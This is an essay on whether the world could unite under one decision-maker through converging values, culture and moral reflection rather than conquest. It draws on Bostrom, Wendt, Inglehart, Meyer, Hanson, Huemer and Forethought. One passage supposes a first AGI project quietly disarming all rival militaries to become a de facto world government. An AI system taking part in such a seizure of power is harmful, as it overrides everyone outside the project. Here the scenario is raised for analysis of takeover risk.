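# Convergence of values and culture as a peaceful route to a single world decision-maker

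## What it would mean for the world to unite by agreement

World unification by agreement is the idea that humanity could come under one highest authority without conquest, because people's cultures, moral views or beliefs grow alike until they act together or accept a common decision-maker. The wish for a single authority over humankind is ancient. Dante wanted an emperor to provide it, and four centuries later the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent alliance among the princes of Europe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. Both men expected an institution to bring peace, whereas on the convergence view people's cultures and views grow alike first, and an institution may follow.

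### What a singleton is

The usual definition of a world with a single decision-maker comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He uses "singleton" for any world order with "a single decision-making agency" at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

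Nothing today comes close to being a single world decision-maker. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that global institutions generally cannot use force against a state that defies them and must rely on inducements such as aid or access to markets. Even a government of the whole Earth would not meet the definition if there were independent space colonies within reach.

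The definition allows the agency to take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. Bostrom's earlier essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) also counts a stable alliance of leading powers and even a widely diffused moral code, provided that the code has some means of enforcing itself. World government is therefore one kind of singleton among many. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all of them end up worse off.

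A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where many different people pursue their own goals under common rules. In an early mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition but already insisted that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind". He suggested that one possible global goal was to let everybody pursue their own ends without coercion.

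The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) sets a stricter standard in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*. His world state holds a monopoly on organised violence, its subjects regard that monopoly as right, and they share a belief that they form a "We". Wendt too leaves room for difference. Culture, economic life and local politics could stay under local control, national armies could survive under a common command structure, and no single person would need to have the final say. A completed European Union extended to the whole world would meet his definition.

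So on either definition, people could go on disagreeing about religion, food and how to live. That makes unity by agreement easier to imagine, since less has to converge. It also means that the world's peoples may grow more alike without coming closer to unity, if they don't converge on the few matters they would have to decide together.

### Ways of getting there without conquest

Bostrom describes three ways a singleton could arise without conquest. In the first, which he calls convergent evolution, every person or culture that advances far enough ends up with the same basic values or aims. The shared values and everyone who holds them would then count as an "agency" in his broad sense, even without a parliament or treaty. In the second, a single moral code spreads because its followers favour one another, so outsiders gain by joining. In the third, broad support for creating a singleton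 could build up if only a singleton can solve problems like arms races and those problems become more important over time. A catastrophe might speed this up, just as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But if a singleton would do more harm than good, enlightened resistance may make one less likely.

Bostrom's passage on shared values is conditional and only two sentences long. In it, he gives no reason to expect advanced cultures to agree and doesn't explain how people with the same goals would decide who does what. The passage is best read as a remark about what the definition permits.

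Bostrom thinks the singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton of some kind, is "more likely true than not". He cites the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, the possibility that support for a singleton will grow as coordination problems become more pressing, and the chance that a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology will give one agency a decisive lead. The hypothesis would be confirmed whether the world united by agreement or was subdued by the owner of the first superintelligence, so his estimate does not show how likely the route through shared values is.

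The historical trend toward fewer political communities is weaker support for a peaceful route than it may seem. Wendt cites an estimate by Robert Carneiro that there were some 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, against fewer than 200 at the time of writing. That count does not distinguish peoples who merged from those overrun by their neighbours. Assadi adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world, so one could equally well extrapolate from history to more competition. *The Future of Human Evolution* also warns against judging the prospects of a singleton by passing trends in world affairs.

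Assadi distinguishes the voluntary formation of a world government, in which national elites cede power to global bodies, from world conquest, and suspects that any real case would mix the two. The mixture could be hard to recognise, because conquest can happen without fighting. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider what might happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all human work, quickly went on to build systems far beyond human ability. Such a project might disarm every other military power without bloodshed and become a de facto world government. That would be peaceful in a sense, but it could happen without the agreement of anyone outside the project.

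### What can grow alike

Talk of the world "growing alike" can refer to at least five different changes, and any of them can happen without the others.

Consumer culture is what people buy, watch, eat and wear. A family that starts eating sushi on Fridays has changed only its tastes. Values are what people hold to be important or right. A man who becomes a father may start to value time at home over promotion at work without changing his taste in music or his beliefs about the world, and without thinking that colleagues who stay late are doing wrong. A moral judgment is a verdict on a particular act or practice, and it can change while the values behind it stay the same. Suppose a woman who goes fishing at weekends has always thought it wrong to cause pain for fun and has always believed that fish feel pain. When a friend connects the two thoughts for her, she comes to judge her hobby wrong.

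Factual beliefs are easier to separate from values. A commuter who learns that the train is quicker than the car still wants to get home early. Identity, finally, is the group a person means by "we". After fifteen years abroad, an emigrant may say "we" of his new country's football team even though his opinions and cooking haven't changed.

In public disputes, facts and values are much harder to separate. Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who each want to benefit the public by handing out political literature. Much of their apparent conflict of values may be a disagreement about which policies work, in which case better social science could help them agree. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, similarly suggests that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect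 different consequences for society. If many disputes are like this, people could come to agree on policy without changing their values. Otherwise, better information will mostly clarify where they differ.

Identity also matters, because on Wendt's account a lasting state depends on people being willing to subordinate their private judgment to a "We". Two nations could share the same tastes, values and beliefs about the facts and still each want its own government, because each has its own "We".

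### Five steps from agreement to a singleton

The claim that convergence could unite the world is a series of claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

1. Values or beliefs grow alike.
2. They do so on matters that bear on collective decisions, such as who may use force, who pays and who decides.
3. People who agree act as one agency, or authorise one to act for them.
4. That agency can keep its supremacy.
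5. None of this rests on force.

Step 2 already excludes much of the evidence people offer for step 1. Showing the same films in every cinema or agreeing universally that honesty is good does not settle a border dispute.

Step 3 is difficult because agreement has to turn into decisions. Assadi notes that if every member of a group has the same goal, so that what benefits one benefits all, there is strictly speaking no collective action problem, because no one is tempted to leave the work to others. Problems with sharing information or supervising joint work could remain. But many shared values do not give people a common goal. Two governments may both hold that "my country should be safe" and go to war over it. Such values are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them, so two parties can share one and still want incompatible things.

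Step 4 follows from the first of the two powers in the definition. According to *The Future of Human Evolution*, a singleton assured of stability must have no outside competitors and must run its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise. It is not obvious how agreement alone could guarantee this. People die, and as Assadi remarks, their successors often disagree with them about values. One dissenting generation could therefore end an agency held together only by agreement.

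Step 5 concerns how people come to agree and how the agency gets its authority. It cannot rule out enforcement afterwards, because an agency that could not stop a challenger would fail step 4, and Wendt says explicitly that cooperation with a world state would be mandatory. Countries that never consent pose a problem. Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining voluntarily than all of them, so anyone proposing a route by agreement has to explain what happens to the rest.

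How the agreement came about also matters. Forethought notes that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and that most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their disapproval may be entirely sincere, but coercion helped produce it, and an opinion survey today would not reveal that.

The main positions lean on different parts of the chain.

| Position | Steps it relies on | How |
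|---|---|---|
| Shared values (Bostrom) | 1 to 5 | Treats people with the same values as already forming an agency, so that step 3 comes almost free |
| Self-enforcing moral code (Bostrom) | 1 to 5 | Conduct grows alike because joining pays; deeper values may still differ |
| Growing public support (Bostrom) | 2 to 5 | Needs agreement on the need for a common authority, and little else |
| A shared world culture | 1, sometimes 2 | Reaches step 2 only where the culture includes political ideas |
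| Moral reflection | 1 and 2 | People reason their way to the same moral views |
| AI systems that give similar answers | 1 | Needs a further argument that the similarity reaches collective decisions |
| World state (Wendt) | 3 and 4 | A common identity and enforceable rules, with conflict as the driving force |

Some writers on moral convergence are not aiming for a singleton. Forethought asks whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes a future good and be motivated to pursue it, and doubts that they would. Assadi gives three ways in which unselfish preferences might converge: disputes may turn out to be factual, inquiry may discover moral truths, or people who idealise their own values in the same way may arrive at the same values. Assadi concludes that this would make it easier for separate powers to coordinate, which helps somewhat with step 3 but leaves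 the powers separate.

The older literature on perpetual peace nearly reverses the order. Saint-Pierre's princes needed only an interest in self-preservation, not a common morality. They would sign an irrevocable treaty, submit their conflicts to a permanent congress, and jointly take up arms against any member who defied it. This argument covers steps 3 and 4, with consent at the start. Rousseau thought the scheme perfectly rational but doubted step 5. He thought the sovereigns of Europe were unlikely to agree voluntarily, so only a revolution could establish the federation, and the revolution might do more harm than the federation would prevent. Kant objected at an earlier step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ideal was a world republic, but for the world as it was he recommended a federation with no state-like power over its members, because he expected a universal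 monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. People who all shared Kant's view might therefore agree about nearly everything and still decline to take step 3.

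## The case from a shared world culture

People who decline to set up a common authority may still act together if their officials work from the same ideas. Governments run similar ministries, divide up the school years in similar ways and ban similar technologies without having signed treaties to do so. On the strongest version of this argument, imitation and talk have already produced part of the coordination that a world authority would supply.

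### Prosperity and the demand for democracy

Modernization theory holds that economic development changes societies in broadly the same direction wherever it happens. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama drew a bold political conclusion in his 1989 essay "The End of History?". He expected events to continue but, according to *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), an article in The Globalist, doubted that anyone would find an alternative to the liberal system once communism had gone. He drew on the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's reading of Hegel, in which peoples compete for recognition more than for material goods. In this account, only masters had recognition for most of history, until the French Revolution established equality as the only rational way to settle the contest. A liberal order recognises everyone equally. Any other regime denies some of its people recognition, so discontent builds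 up, which in theory does not happen in a liberal democracy.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel describe a mechanism whose steps can be checked with surveys. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) they link three changes: people gain resources, come to value self-expression, and win civil and political liberties. Their later article, *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), explains how each leads to the next. Industrialisation replaces religious authority with bureaucracy and hierarchy, and can lead to fascism or communism as well as to democracy. The decisive change comes later, in knowledge economies. Young people who have never had to worry about survival, and whose jobs train them to use their own judgment, come to value free choice, tolerance and a say in decisions. They want democracy and are better at getting it, and a government that represses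 them damages an economy that depends on them.

Inglehart and Welzel qualify the theory heavily. Leaders and national events can divert the sequence, economic collapse can reverse it, and a country's religious past has a lasting influence. Countries can also move in the same direction without becoming more alike. The publics of nearly all rich countries moved towards self-expression, but their relative positions hardly changed.

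These values also fit poorly with a world authority. Inglehart and Welzel describe a shift from group conformity to human diversity and "from state authority to individual autonomy". People who had completed this shift would probably demand more of a distant world body than their grandparents would have.

The political record since 1989 is worse than the theory's admirers hoped. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It estimated that the level of democracy for the average person had fallen back to where it was in 1978, and it no longer classed the United States as a liberal democracy. By the institute's estimates, which Democracy Without Borders summarises, 74% of people live in autocracies and only 7% in liberal democracies. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion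 in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of the drop. Counting India as a democracy would make that fall much smaller, but democracies would still be a minority of countries.

A defender of Fukuyama can reply that he was talking about ideas, and that today's autocracies offer no doctrine with the worldwide appeal communism once had. But Fukuyama himself now argues that many people don't want to be everyone else's equals. They want others to recognise them as superior in some respect, and peace and prosperity leave them restless. If so, equal recognition does not settle the contest between ideologies. In an interview with Dalmia, *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative* (2026), Fukuyama still defends the view that history has a direction, but he fears that pessimism about democracy can be self-fulfilling, because people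 who don't believe in its future won't vote or support its institutions. The outcome then depends partly on what people believe about it, which is a weaker claim than the 1989 essay seemed to make.

Even complete success would produce nearly two hundred liberal democracies, each with its own army and its own taxes.

### Why governments look alike

Modernization theorists attribute similarities between societies to similar conditions within them. Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997), in *World Society and the Nation-State*, attribute them to shared models of what a proper country is like, which international organisations, professional bodies and scientists spread around the world. The sociologists ask the reader to imagine that explorers discover an unknown society on an island. Much of its future would be easy to predict, even with no knowledge of its history or customs. It would soon have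 a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, a census, economic statistics, modern schools and a list of citizens' rights. Experts would identify its forms of discrimination and deplore them. An economist could propose policies from a few standard tables, without visiting.

On this theory, governments behave more like actors following a script than like independent planners. A new state needs other states to recognise it, so it describes itself in the accepted terms when it applies. Once it has declared itself a modern state devoted to progress and rights, it adopts policies to match. International bodies offer help if it can't carry out those policies, and if it refuses to, its own citizens can cite its declarations against it with support from foreign activists.

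The best evidence for a shared world culture is that countries are similar where other theories predict they should differ. Women's university enrolment rose rapidly everywhere at about the same time. It should have risen mainly in developed economies if it followed economic need, or in Western countries and not Islamic ones if it followed local culture. School structure is another example. In the 1950s UNESCO's statisticians chose to report enrolment as six years of primary school and then two stages of three years each, so that the figures would be comparable. In later decades many countries arranged their actual schools on that pattern, generally without asking whether it suited them.

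South Sudan closely resembled the hypothetical island. It became independent on 9 July 2011 and joined the United Nations five days later. It had a full set of ministries and a constitution with a bill of rights, but by the end of 2013 it was in civil war.

Meyer and colleagues call such gaps between form and practice "decoupling" and treat them as a consequence of the theory. A government that copies a model made elsewhere will often lack the means to make it work. Founding a ministry of education is easier than building schools. A government that can't manage even the ministry may write a plan, and one that can't plan may put the principle in its constitution, which is why poor countries' constitutions often make promises that their states can't keep. *The World Polity and Political Culture* adds a more self-interested reason for copying, which is that the models are easy to adopt and governments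 that conform may receive aid, loans and credit more readily. A finance minister who needs a loan may sign a declaration without believing it, so similar declarations are poor evidence of similar values.

Commitments made for show can still have effects. An environment agency set up for show employs engineers and gives a target to campaigners, who then press for real environmental protection. Meyer and colleagues also argue that even rebels against world culture mostly conform to it, since religious fundamentalists also want mass schooling, modern health care and a strong nation. They count the world's growing list of recognised problems as evidence for the theory, because torture and corruption, once treated as routine, now cause scandal. The point about fundamentalists is shrewd, but if obedience, rebellion and outrage at violations all confirm the theory, little could count against it.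 The enrolment figures are better evidence because they could have come out differently.

Later work in the same tradition no longer assumes a single script. In *The Social Foundations of Academic Freedom*, Lerch, Frank and Schofer (2023) studied 155 countries from 1960 to 2022, comparing each country with itself over time. Academic freedom tended to be greater when a country had more ties to liberal international institutions, and lower when it had more ties to illiberal ones, such as those of the communist bloc. The world average rose from the 1980s until about 2000, then levelled off and has begun to decline. These results don't establish which came first, since a government that wants to discipline its professors may also seek ties to illiberal institutions. Still, if there are rival scripts, as the related idea of "multiple modernities" also holds, countries that copy them can end up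 in separate camps.

A deeper problem with expecting world culture to lead to world unity is that the model that has spread most successfully is the sovereign state. More than 130 new states have formed since 1945, and Meyer and colleagues note that countries that gain sovereignty almost never become dependencies again. When the Soviet Union broke up, its republics became formally sovereign states whether or not they were ready. People who absorb this culture learn that a people is entitled to govern itself and that national governments should deal with global problems.

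### Hanson's world elite

Meyer's theory mostly concerns how states present and organise themselves, while the economist Robin Hanson is more interested in what they permit. A book he had been discussing maintains that American regulation stifled nuclear power and aviation. In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks why, if so, other countries didn't seize the chance. Dozens of countries compete, and one country's refusal to use a technology ought to make the others keener to use it, yet they mostly made the same choice.

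Hanson finds the pattern in several other fields. The United States first handled radio spectrum through something like property rights, then nationalised it under Herbert Hoover's influence, and nearly every other country copied what he regards as the worse system. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it did not. In February 2020 health authorities were still talking of treating the new coronavirus like earlier ones. Then, by his account, the world's elites discussed it at length and agreed that this virus was different, and most of the world adopted lockdowns and masks.

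Hanson's explanation is that elites in different countries talk to one another until they agree. Regulators then adopt the agreed policy, because a regulator who departs from it and fails will get far more blame than one who fails while following it. Experts take part in the discussion, but elites can overrule them or side with contrarian experts. Nobody is in charge, although some people have far more influence than others. Hanson compares this to forager bands, which settled disputes by gossiping until a view emerged, and anyone who ignored that view lost status. If he is right, policy should vary more between decades than between countries, because elites change their minds together.

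Each of Hanson's main examples has a competing explanation, and he raises some of them himself. Nuclear power is closely related to nuclear weapons, so the great powers had reason to pressure other countries, few of which could build reactors on their own terms. National nuclear policies have also diverged. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Radio signals cross borders, so neighbouring countries have to coordinate whatever their elites think. The economist John Nye pointed out to Hanson that only a few countries can work on a new technology at first. Those countries write the first rules, and cautious latecomers may hesitate to defy them. A commenter on the post suggested that regulators facing similar problems simply move towards best practice.

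Hanson replies to that last suggestion that the usual policies are often far from obviously right, and that a sudden change by all regulators at once, without strong new evidence, is especially telling. Simultaneous change is a good test because rules inherited from early adopters should stay as they are, whereas a shared conversation can change everyone's rules together. But the pandemic is a poor case for this test. Every country faced the same virus within weeks, and most had seen hospitals in northern Italy fill up before they locked down, which most people would call new evidence.

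The consensus has also proved looser than Hanson thought. He complained that authorities everywhere had rejected challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, as well as cheap, fast, less reliable tests. Britain began a challenge trial in early 2021 and was soon giving away millions of the cheap tests. He also said that regulation blocked public prediction markets, where people bet on events, almost everywhere. In a later interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Ivan opens by congratulating him on the success of two such markets, Polymarket and Kalshi.

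Cloning is his strongest case. Many countries have the necessary laboratories, cloning has no direct effects across borders, and great-power pressure is not an obvious explanation. Still, one strong case gives little support to a theory of how the world is run. The fear of blame he describes is plausible, though, and it could well make officials timid where neither treaties nor powerful neighbours constrain them.

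### The danger of having only one culture

In 2020 Hanson complained that elite consensus leaves too little room for experiment. He now thinks that consensus may bring down civilisation. In explaining his argument to Ivan, he compares cultures to species. He argues that harmful customs die out only if there are many cultures to compare, if those with harmful customs fare worse, and if neither the surroundings nor the customs change too fast.

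According to Hanson, the world in 1700 had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of a thousand or so people each, most of them close to starvation. A village that adopted a ruinous marriage custom disappeared, and its neighbours absorbed what was left. The world economy took about a thousand years to double. Nation-builders then forced the villages into one or two hundred national cultures, and over the past century the elites of those nations have merged into what he calls a monoculture. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, activists change customs on purpose, and wealth and peace allow failing cultures to survive.

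Hanson argues that people within one big culture can't do all the experimenting, because some practices can't vary from person to person. Employees can't each invent their own rules for keeping records, so record-keeping improves mainly when better-run firms drive out worse ones. Much of law and morality works the same way on a larger scale. The variety that people usually celebrate, in food, clothes and holidays, doesn't help, because people with different tastes, such as fans of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, still marry, work and bring up children in much the same way.

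The weakest part of this history is its last step, the monoculture. Hanson relies largely on his impression that the ambitious young people he meets are anxious to show they would fit into any international organisation, which is to be expected of people who want such jobs. Inglehart and Welzel found that university graduates' values still reflected their own countries. The basic values of highly educated Americans were closer to those of less educated Americans than to those of educated Europeans. Hanson's elite is a much smaller group than graduates and might be more uniform, but when Ivan asked for numbers, Hanson replied that the hard part was deciding how to weigh the different dimensions of culture. Hanson's own *World Value Drift* reports on a survey study in which national values moved apart between 1981 and 2022.

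His evidence for a return to forager habits does not fill the gap. For *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he asked three AI language models to list a hundred cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to classify them. Of the changes the models could classify, 89% of those from the past century went in the forager direction, compared with 37% of those from 1400 to 1726. The exercise covers only the West, and it measures the direction of change there, not whether places like Nairobi and Seoul are becoming more alike.

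Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic critique by Hanson's interviewer, accepts that there is a monoculture but doubts that a collapse will follow. Hanson expects falling birth rates to shrink the population and thereby halt innovation. He relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says that its results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, think that universities and laboratories have made innovation depend less on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

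If the decline does come, Hanson expects insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim, to inherit the world. The Amish number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that pace they would need nearly three centuries to match today's world population, and few growth rates last that long. Even if the forecast is wrong, it shows that Hanson does not expect his world elite to keep its position, although it can sway regulators almost everywhere.

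### When countries break ranks

Bostrom's singleton can stop any challenger and controls taxes and territory. The closest equivalent in Hanson's account is power over which practices spread. His example is Iran, which he describes to Ivan as the only country that allows organ donation. He must mean paid donation, since unpaid donation is legal in most of the world. No one has forced Iran to stop, but other governments decline to follow, so the practice has not spread.

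University policy is a harder test, because more governments dissent and one of them, Hungary, belongs to the European Union. Lerch and colleagues describe how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary banned gender studies and drove out the Central European University, while Turkey dismissed and prosecuted critical academics and China tightened its scrutiny of universities. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law Hungary had used against the university was illegal, but by then the university had moved to Vienna. Shared norms alone could hardly have done better than a court with binding powers.

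The definition is hardest to meet on questions of territory. Meyer and colleagues observed in 1997 that states no longer announce conquest as a goal and have renamed their war departments as departments of defence. Russia kept to that convention in February 2022, when it called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation" to protect people. A week later the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but its troops stayed. Many governments imposed sanctions or sent weapons to Ukraine, but each had to decide for itself, and China and India, which had abstained, imposed no sanctions.

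## The case from moral reflection and moral progress

Some philosophers think that people who reason carefully about morality tend towards the same views wherever they start, and that history already shows this happening. This agreement would be deeper than the kind governments reach by copying one another's ministries and declarations, which they can do while their citizens disagree about right and wrong. If these philosophers are right, argument could produce the shared values that a world authority would rest on, without anyone having to impose them.

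### Why reasoning might lead to one place

Peter Singer gave the idea its best-known form in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). In his account, our ancestors cared about their kin and about neighbours who returned favours. But because they lived in groups, they had to justify their conduct to one another with reasons that others could accept, not just their own self-interest. Singer thinks that people who begin to reason this way find it hard to stop where they would like. A man who grants that his neighbour's pain matters as much as his own will eventually have to explain why a foreigner's pain matters less, and then why an animal's does. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Cofnas reads Singer as claiming that people perceive moral truth through reason and that this widens the circle of those they care about.

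A nationalist, though, can consistently grant that a foreigner's pain is just as bad as a compatriot's and still hold that he owes more to compatriots, as a mother owes more to her own children. To be consistent, he must also accept that foreigners may be just as loyal to their own countries, so each country would keep its own government.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit expected that people would hold similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also tried to show that the best versions of three rival ethical traditions already agree about which acts are wrong. He thought that evolution had distorted humanity's early moral beliefs but that true ones "are becoming more and more widely held" (quoted by Cofnas). Nobody has ever met Parfit's conditions, so today's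 moral disagreements do not refute his view and agreement among actual people does little to confirm it.

Assadi describes three routes to shared unselfish preferences. The first, settling factual disputes, works only if people believe the results of better research. The second, discovering moral truths, requires that such truths exist, as truths about physics do. Assadi has more doubts about the third, in which people idealise the values they already have, for instance by correcting factual errors and removing contradictions. There may be no single correct way to do this, and people who used the same method might still get different results because they began with different values.

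All three routes leave selfish preferences unchanged. Assadi suggests that wealth may weaken them, because a rich person gains less from each further dollar and so has less reason to risk a fight over it. A rich neighbour is also a more tempting target, but he cites an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that people become satisfied quickly enough as they grow richer that conflict becomes less attractive overall. Assadi adds that this depends on present human psychology, which could change.

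### Huemer's argument from history

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that large-scale agreement on liberalism is already under way and that moral truth explains it. By liberalism he means the broad outlook, now shared by nearly every ethicist, that people are moral equals, each deserves respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. For most of history, people held very different views. Aristotle classed the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting or war. In 1804 the sitting US vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and slavery is now illegal in every country.

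Huemer doesn't think moral attitudes changed by random drift, because attitudes to slavery, war, torture and the rights of women moved in the same direction for centuries, in nearly every society, and the changes all fit a single outlook. Biological evolution is too slow to explain changes like the decline of racism in the 1960s, and saying that "culture" changed only restates what needs explaining.

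His own explanation requires people to have only modest abilities. In any generation, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors. They don't see the whole truth, because it is hard to take seriously a view far from the prevailing one. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Reformers like Locke tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so society moves a little towards their view, and the next reformers start from there. Once toleration of all believers was normal, people could see the case for tolerating atheists too.

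Cofnas accepts the trend but explains it by self-interest and empathy, without assuming that anyone detects moral truths. Most people dislike being bullied by those above them, and he thinks this is largely why hunter-gatherers overthrew their domineering males roughly 200,000 years ago and why later peoples rose against kings. Farming brought hierarchies back, and rulers with armies were harder to remove, so the second revolt has been slow. As societies become safer, people see violence less often, find it more shocking and sympathise more readily with strangers.

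The coincidence that impresses Huemer is also less striking because countries and causes influenced one another. Britain pressed much of the world to give up the slave trade. In 1850 its warships seized slave ships in a Brazilian harbour, and Brazil banned the trade within months. Several early American campaigners for women's votes had learned to organise in the movement against slavery. The abolition of slavery in every country is therefore far weaker evidence than it would be if each country had independently concluded that slavery was wrong.

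Hanson makes a simpler objection in *Testing Moral Progress*. Convergence means that opinions vary less, and it isn't obvious to him that they vary less now than thousands of years ago. He thinks rising wealth explains the changes in opinion better than moral learning does. Huemer points out that the rich aristocrats of the past were not at all liberal. But a society's wealth can have effects that a person's own wealth does not. Hanson's example is that rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even when rich and poor people within a society have about the same number.

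These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Huemer is right, reformers should keep moving societies toward shared values even as conditions change. If Cofnas or Hanson is right, the agreement depends on prosperity and safety, and a poorer or more frightened world could lose it. Huemer wrote that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe", whereas the V-Dem Institute now counts more autocracies than democracies. A trend measured in centuries can survive a decade or two of reversal, but this reversal concerns who should make decisions, and a world authority would need agreement on that question.

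Huemer also counts the end of the British and French empires as moral progress. He thinks the British could have kept theirs but gave it up out of conscience. Those empires had put hundreds of millions of people under common governments, and liberal values helped break them up. A voluntary world union would not be an empire, but the episode suggests that people can become more liberal and want more separate governments.

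### What kind of agreement a singleton needs

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the fullest case against expecting moral agreement. They ask how likely "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence" would be after the arrival of AGI, assuming that no catastrophe or early irreversible decision gets in the way. Convergence is widespread if it includes most people with power, accurate if those people correctly understand what makes the future good, and motivational if they are significantly moved to pursue it. They must be moved to pursue whatever is actually good, so a woman devoted to helping the poor has the right motivation only if she would change course on learning that something else was better.

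In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they think convergence of this kind is unlikely, and they put more hope in bargains between people who still disagree. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people expect convergence, even some who doubt that there are moral truths. These people think the future would have quite a good chance of being close to the best possible even if one person ruled the world. Anyone who believes this has little reason to fear a world authority, since it would hardly matter who ran it.

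For a singleton to form by agreement, people must agree widely and act on their agreement, but they don't have to be right. Assadi mentions medieval Christians, early Muslims and twentieth-century Marxist-Leninists who hoped to unite the world in a single state based on their beliefs. They can't all have been right, yet any of these creeds might have produced a singleton if everyone had held it. The believers wouldn't have needed to be open to changing course either, since people fixed on the same cause can work together very well.

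Founding a world authority would require less agreement about values than choosing an ideal future. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value. If so, two people who differ slightly about what is good may each think that the other's ideal future wastes most of that value. The founders of a world authority would have to agree about force, taxes and who decides, but they could settle the best use of distant galaxies later.

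Some of the essay's objections are therefore irrelevant to whether shared values could produce a singleton. One is that modern people were bound to find that history has moved towards modern values. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Douglas Hofstadter's image of friends on a beach at sunset, who each see the line of reflected light pointing straight at them. This objection is a good reason to doubt that modern values are correct, but not that people share them. Other objections would count against agreement of any kind.

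### Agreement that present conditions produce

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and the freedom to run one's own life are good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this agreement reveals little about people's ultimate aims, because such things help with almost any aim. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of people's wishes will both want a cure for malaria. They could disagree once technology is much more powerful. The first might steer people towards uniform bliss with hardly any wishes left, which the second would see as a loss.

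Agreement on useful things, such as health and safety, may be enough to start a political union. States keep order and run hospitals for citizens who disagree about the purpose of life. But a singleton also has to last, which is harder. An authority founded on that agreement might one day have to hold together people who can pursue their ultimate aims directly and have begun to want very different worlds.

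Some agreement came from pressure, as when the Mormon Church banned polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a revelation that MacAskill and Moorhouse call convenient. They also cite religious conversion by conquest and the embrace of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. People also face constant, gentler pressure, because voicing unusual moral views risks disapproval and makes it harder to trade and cooperate with others. Many therefore conform outwardly, and in time they often come to believe what they profess.

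In the Mormon, German and Japanese cases, people changed their minds after a government or an army had left them little choice. Agreement reached this way is poor evidence of moral truth, but it can be a sound basis for common institutions. West German democracy, for example, long outlasted the occupation. Because coercion came first, these cases give less support to the idea of a peaceful route to a single world decision-maker.

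### Two people walking from the same spot

People may agree as much as they do because they have hardly begun to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. The Forethought essay gives a mathematical version in a note, in which views wander at random.

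Suppose that two people start with the same moral view, and reflection moves each of them *n* steps of length one, every step in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel out, so each person typically ends up √*n* from the start, where "typically" means the square root of the average squared distance. Since the two move independently, their average squared distances add up, and the gap between them is typically √(2*n*), or about 4.5 after 10 steps and 45 after 1,000. A hundred times as much reflection therefore makes the gap ten times as wide. If they walked in straight lines in different directions, it would make the gap a hundred times as wide.

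Now suppose that something pulls both people towards a shared point, moving each of them a fraction *k* of the way there before each step. This multiplies the average squared gap by (1 − *k*)², and the steps then add 2. The average squared gap therefore levels off at 2/(1 − (1 − *k*)²). For a pull of 1%, that is about 100, which corresponds to a gap of about 10.

| Steps each person takes | Typical gap, no pull | Typical gap, 1% pull | Typical gap, 10% pull |
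|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 10 | 3.2 |

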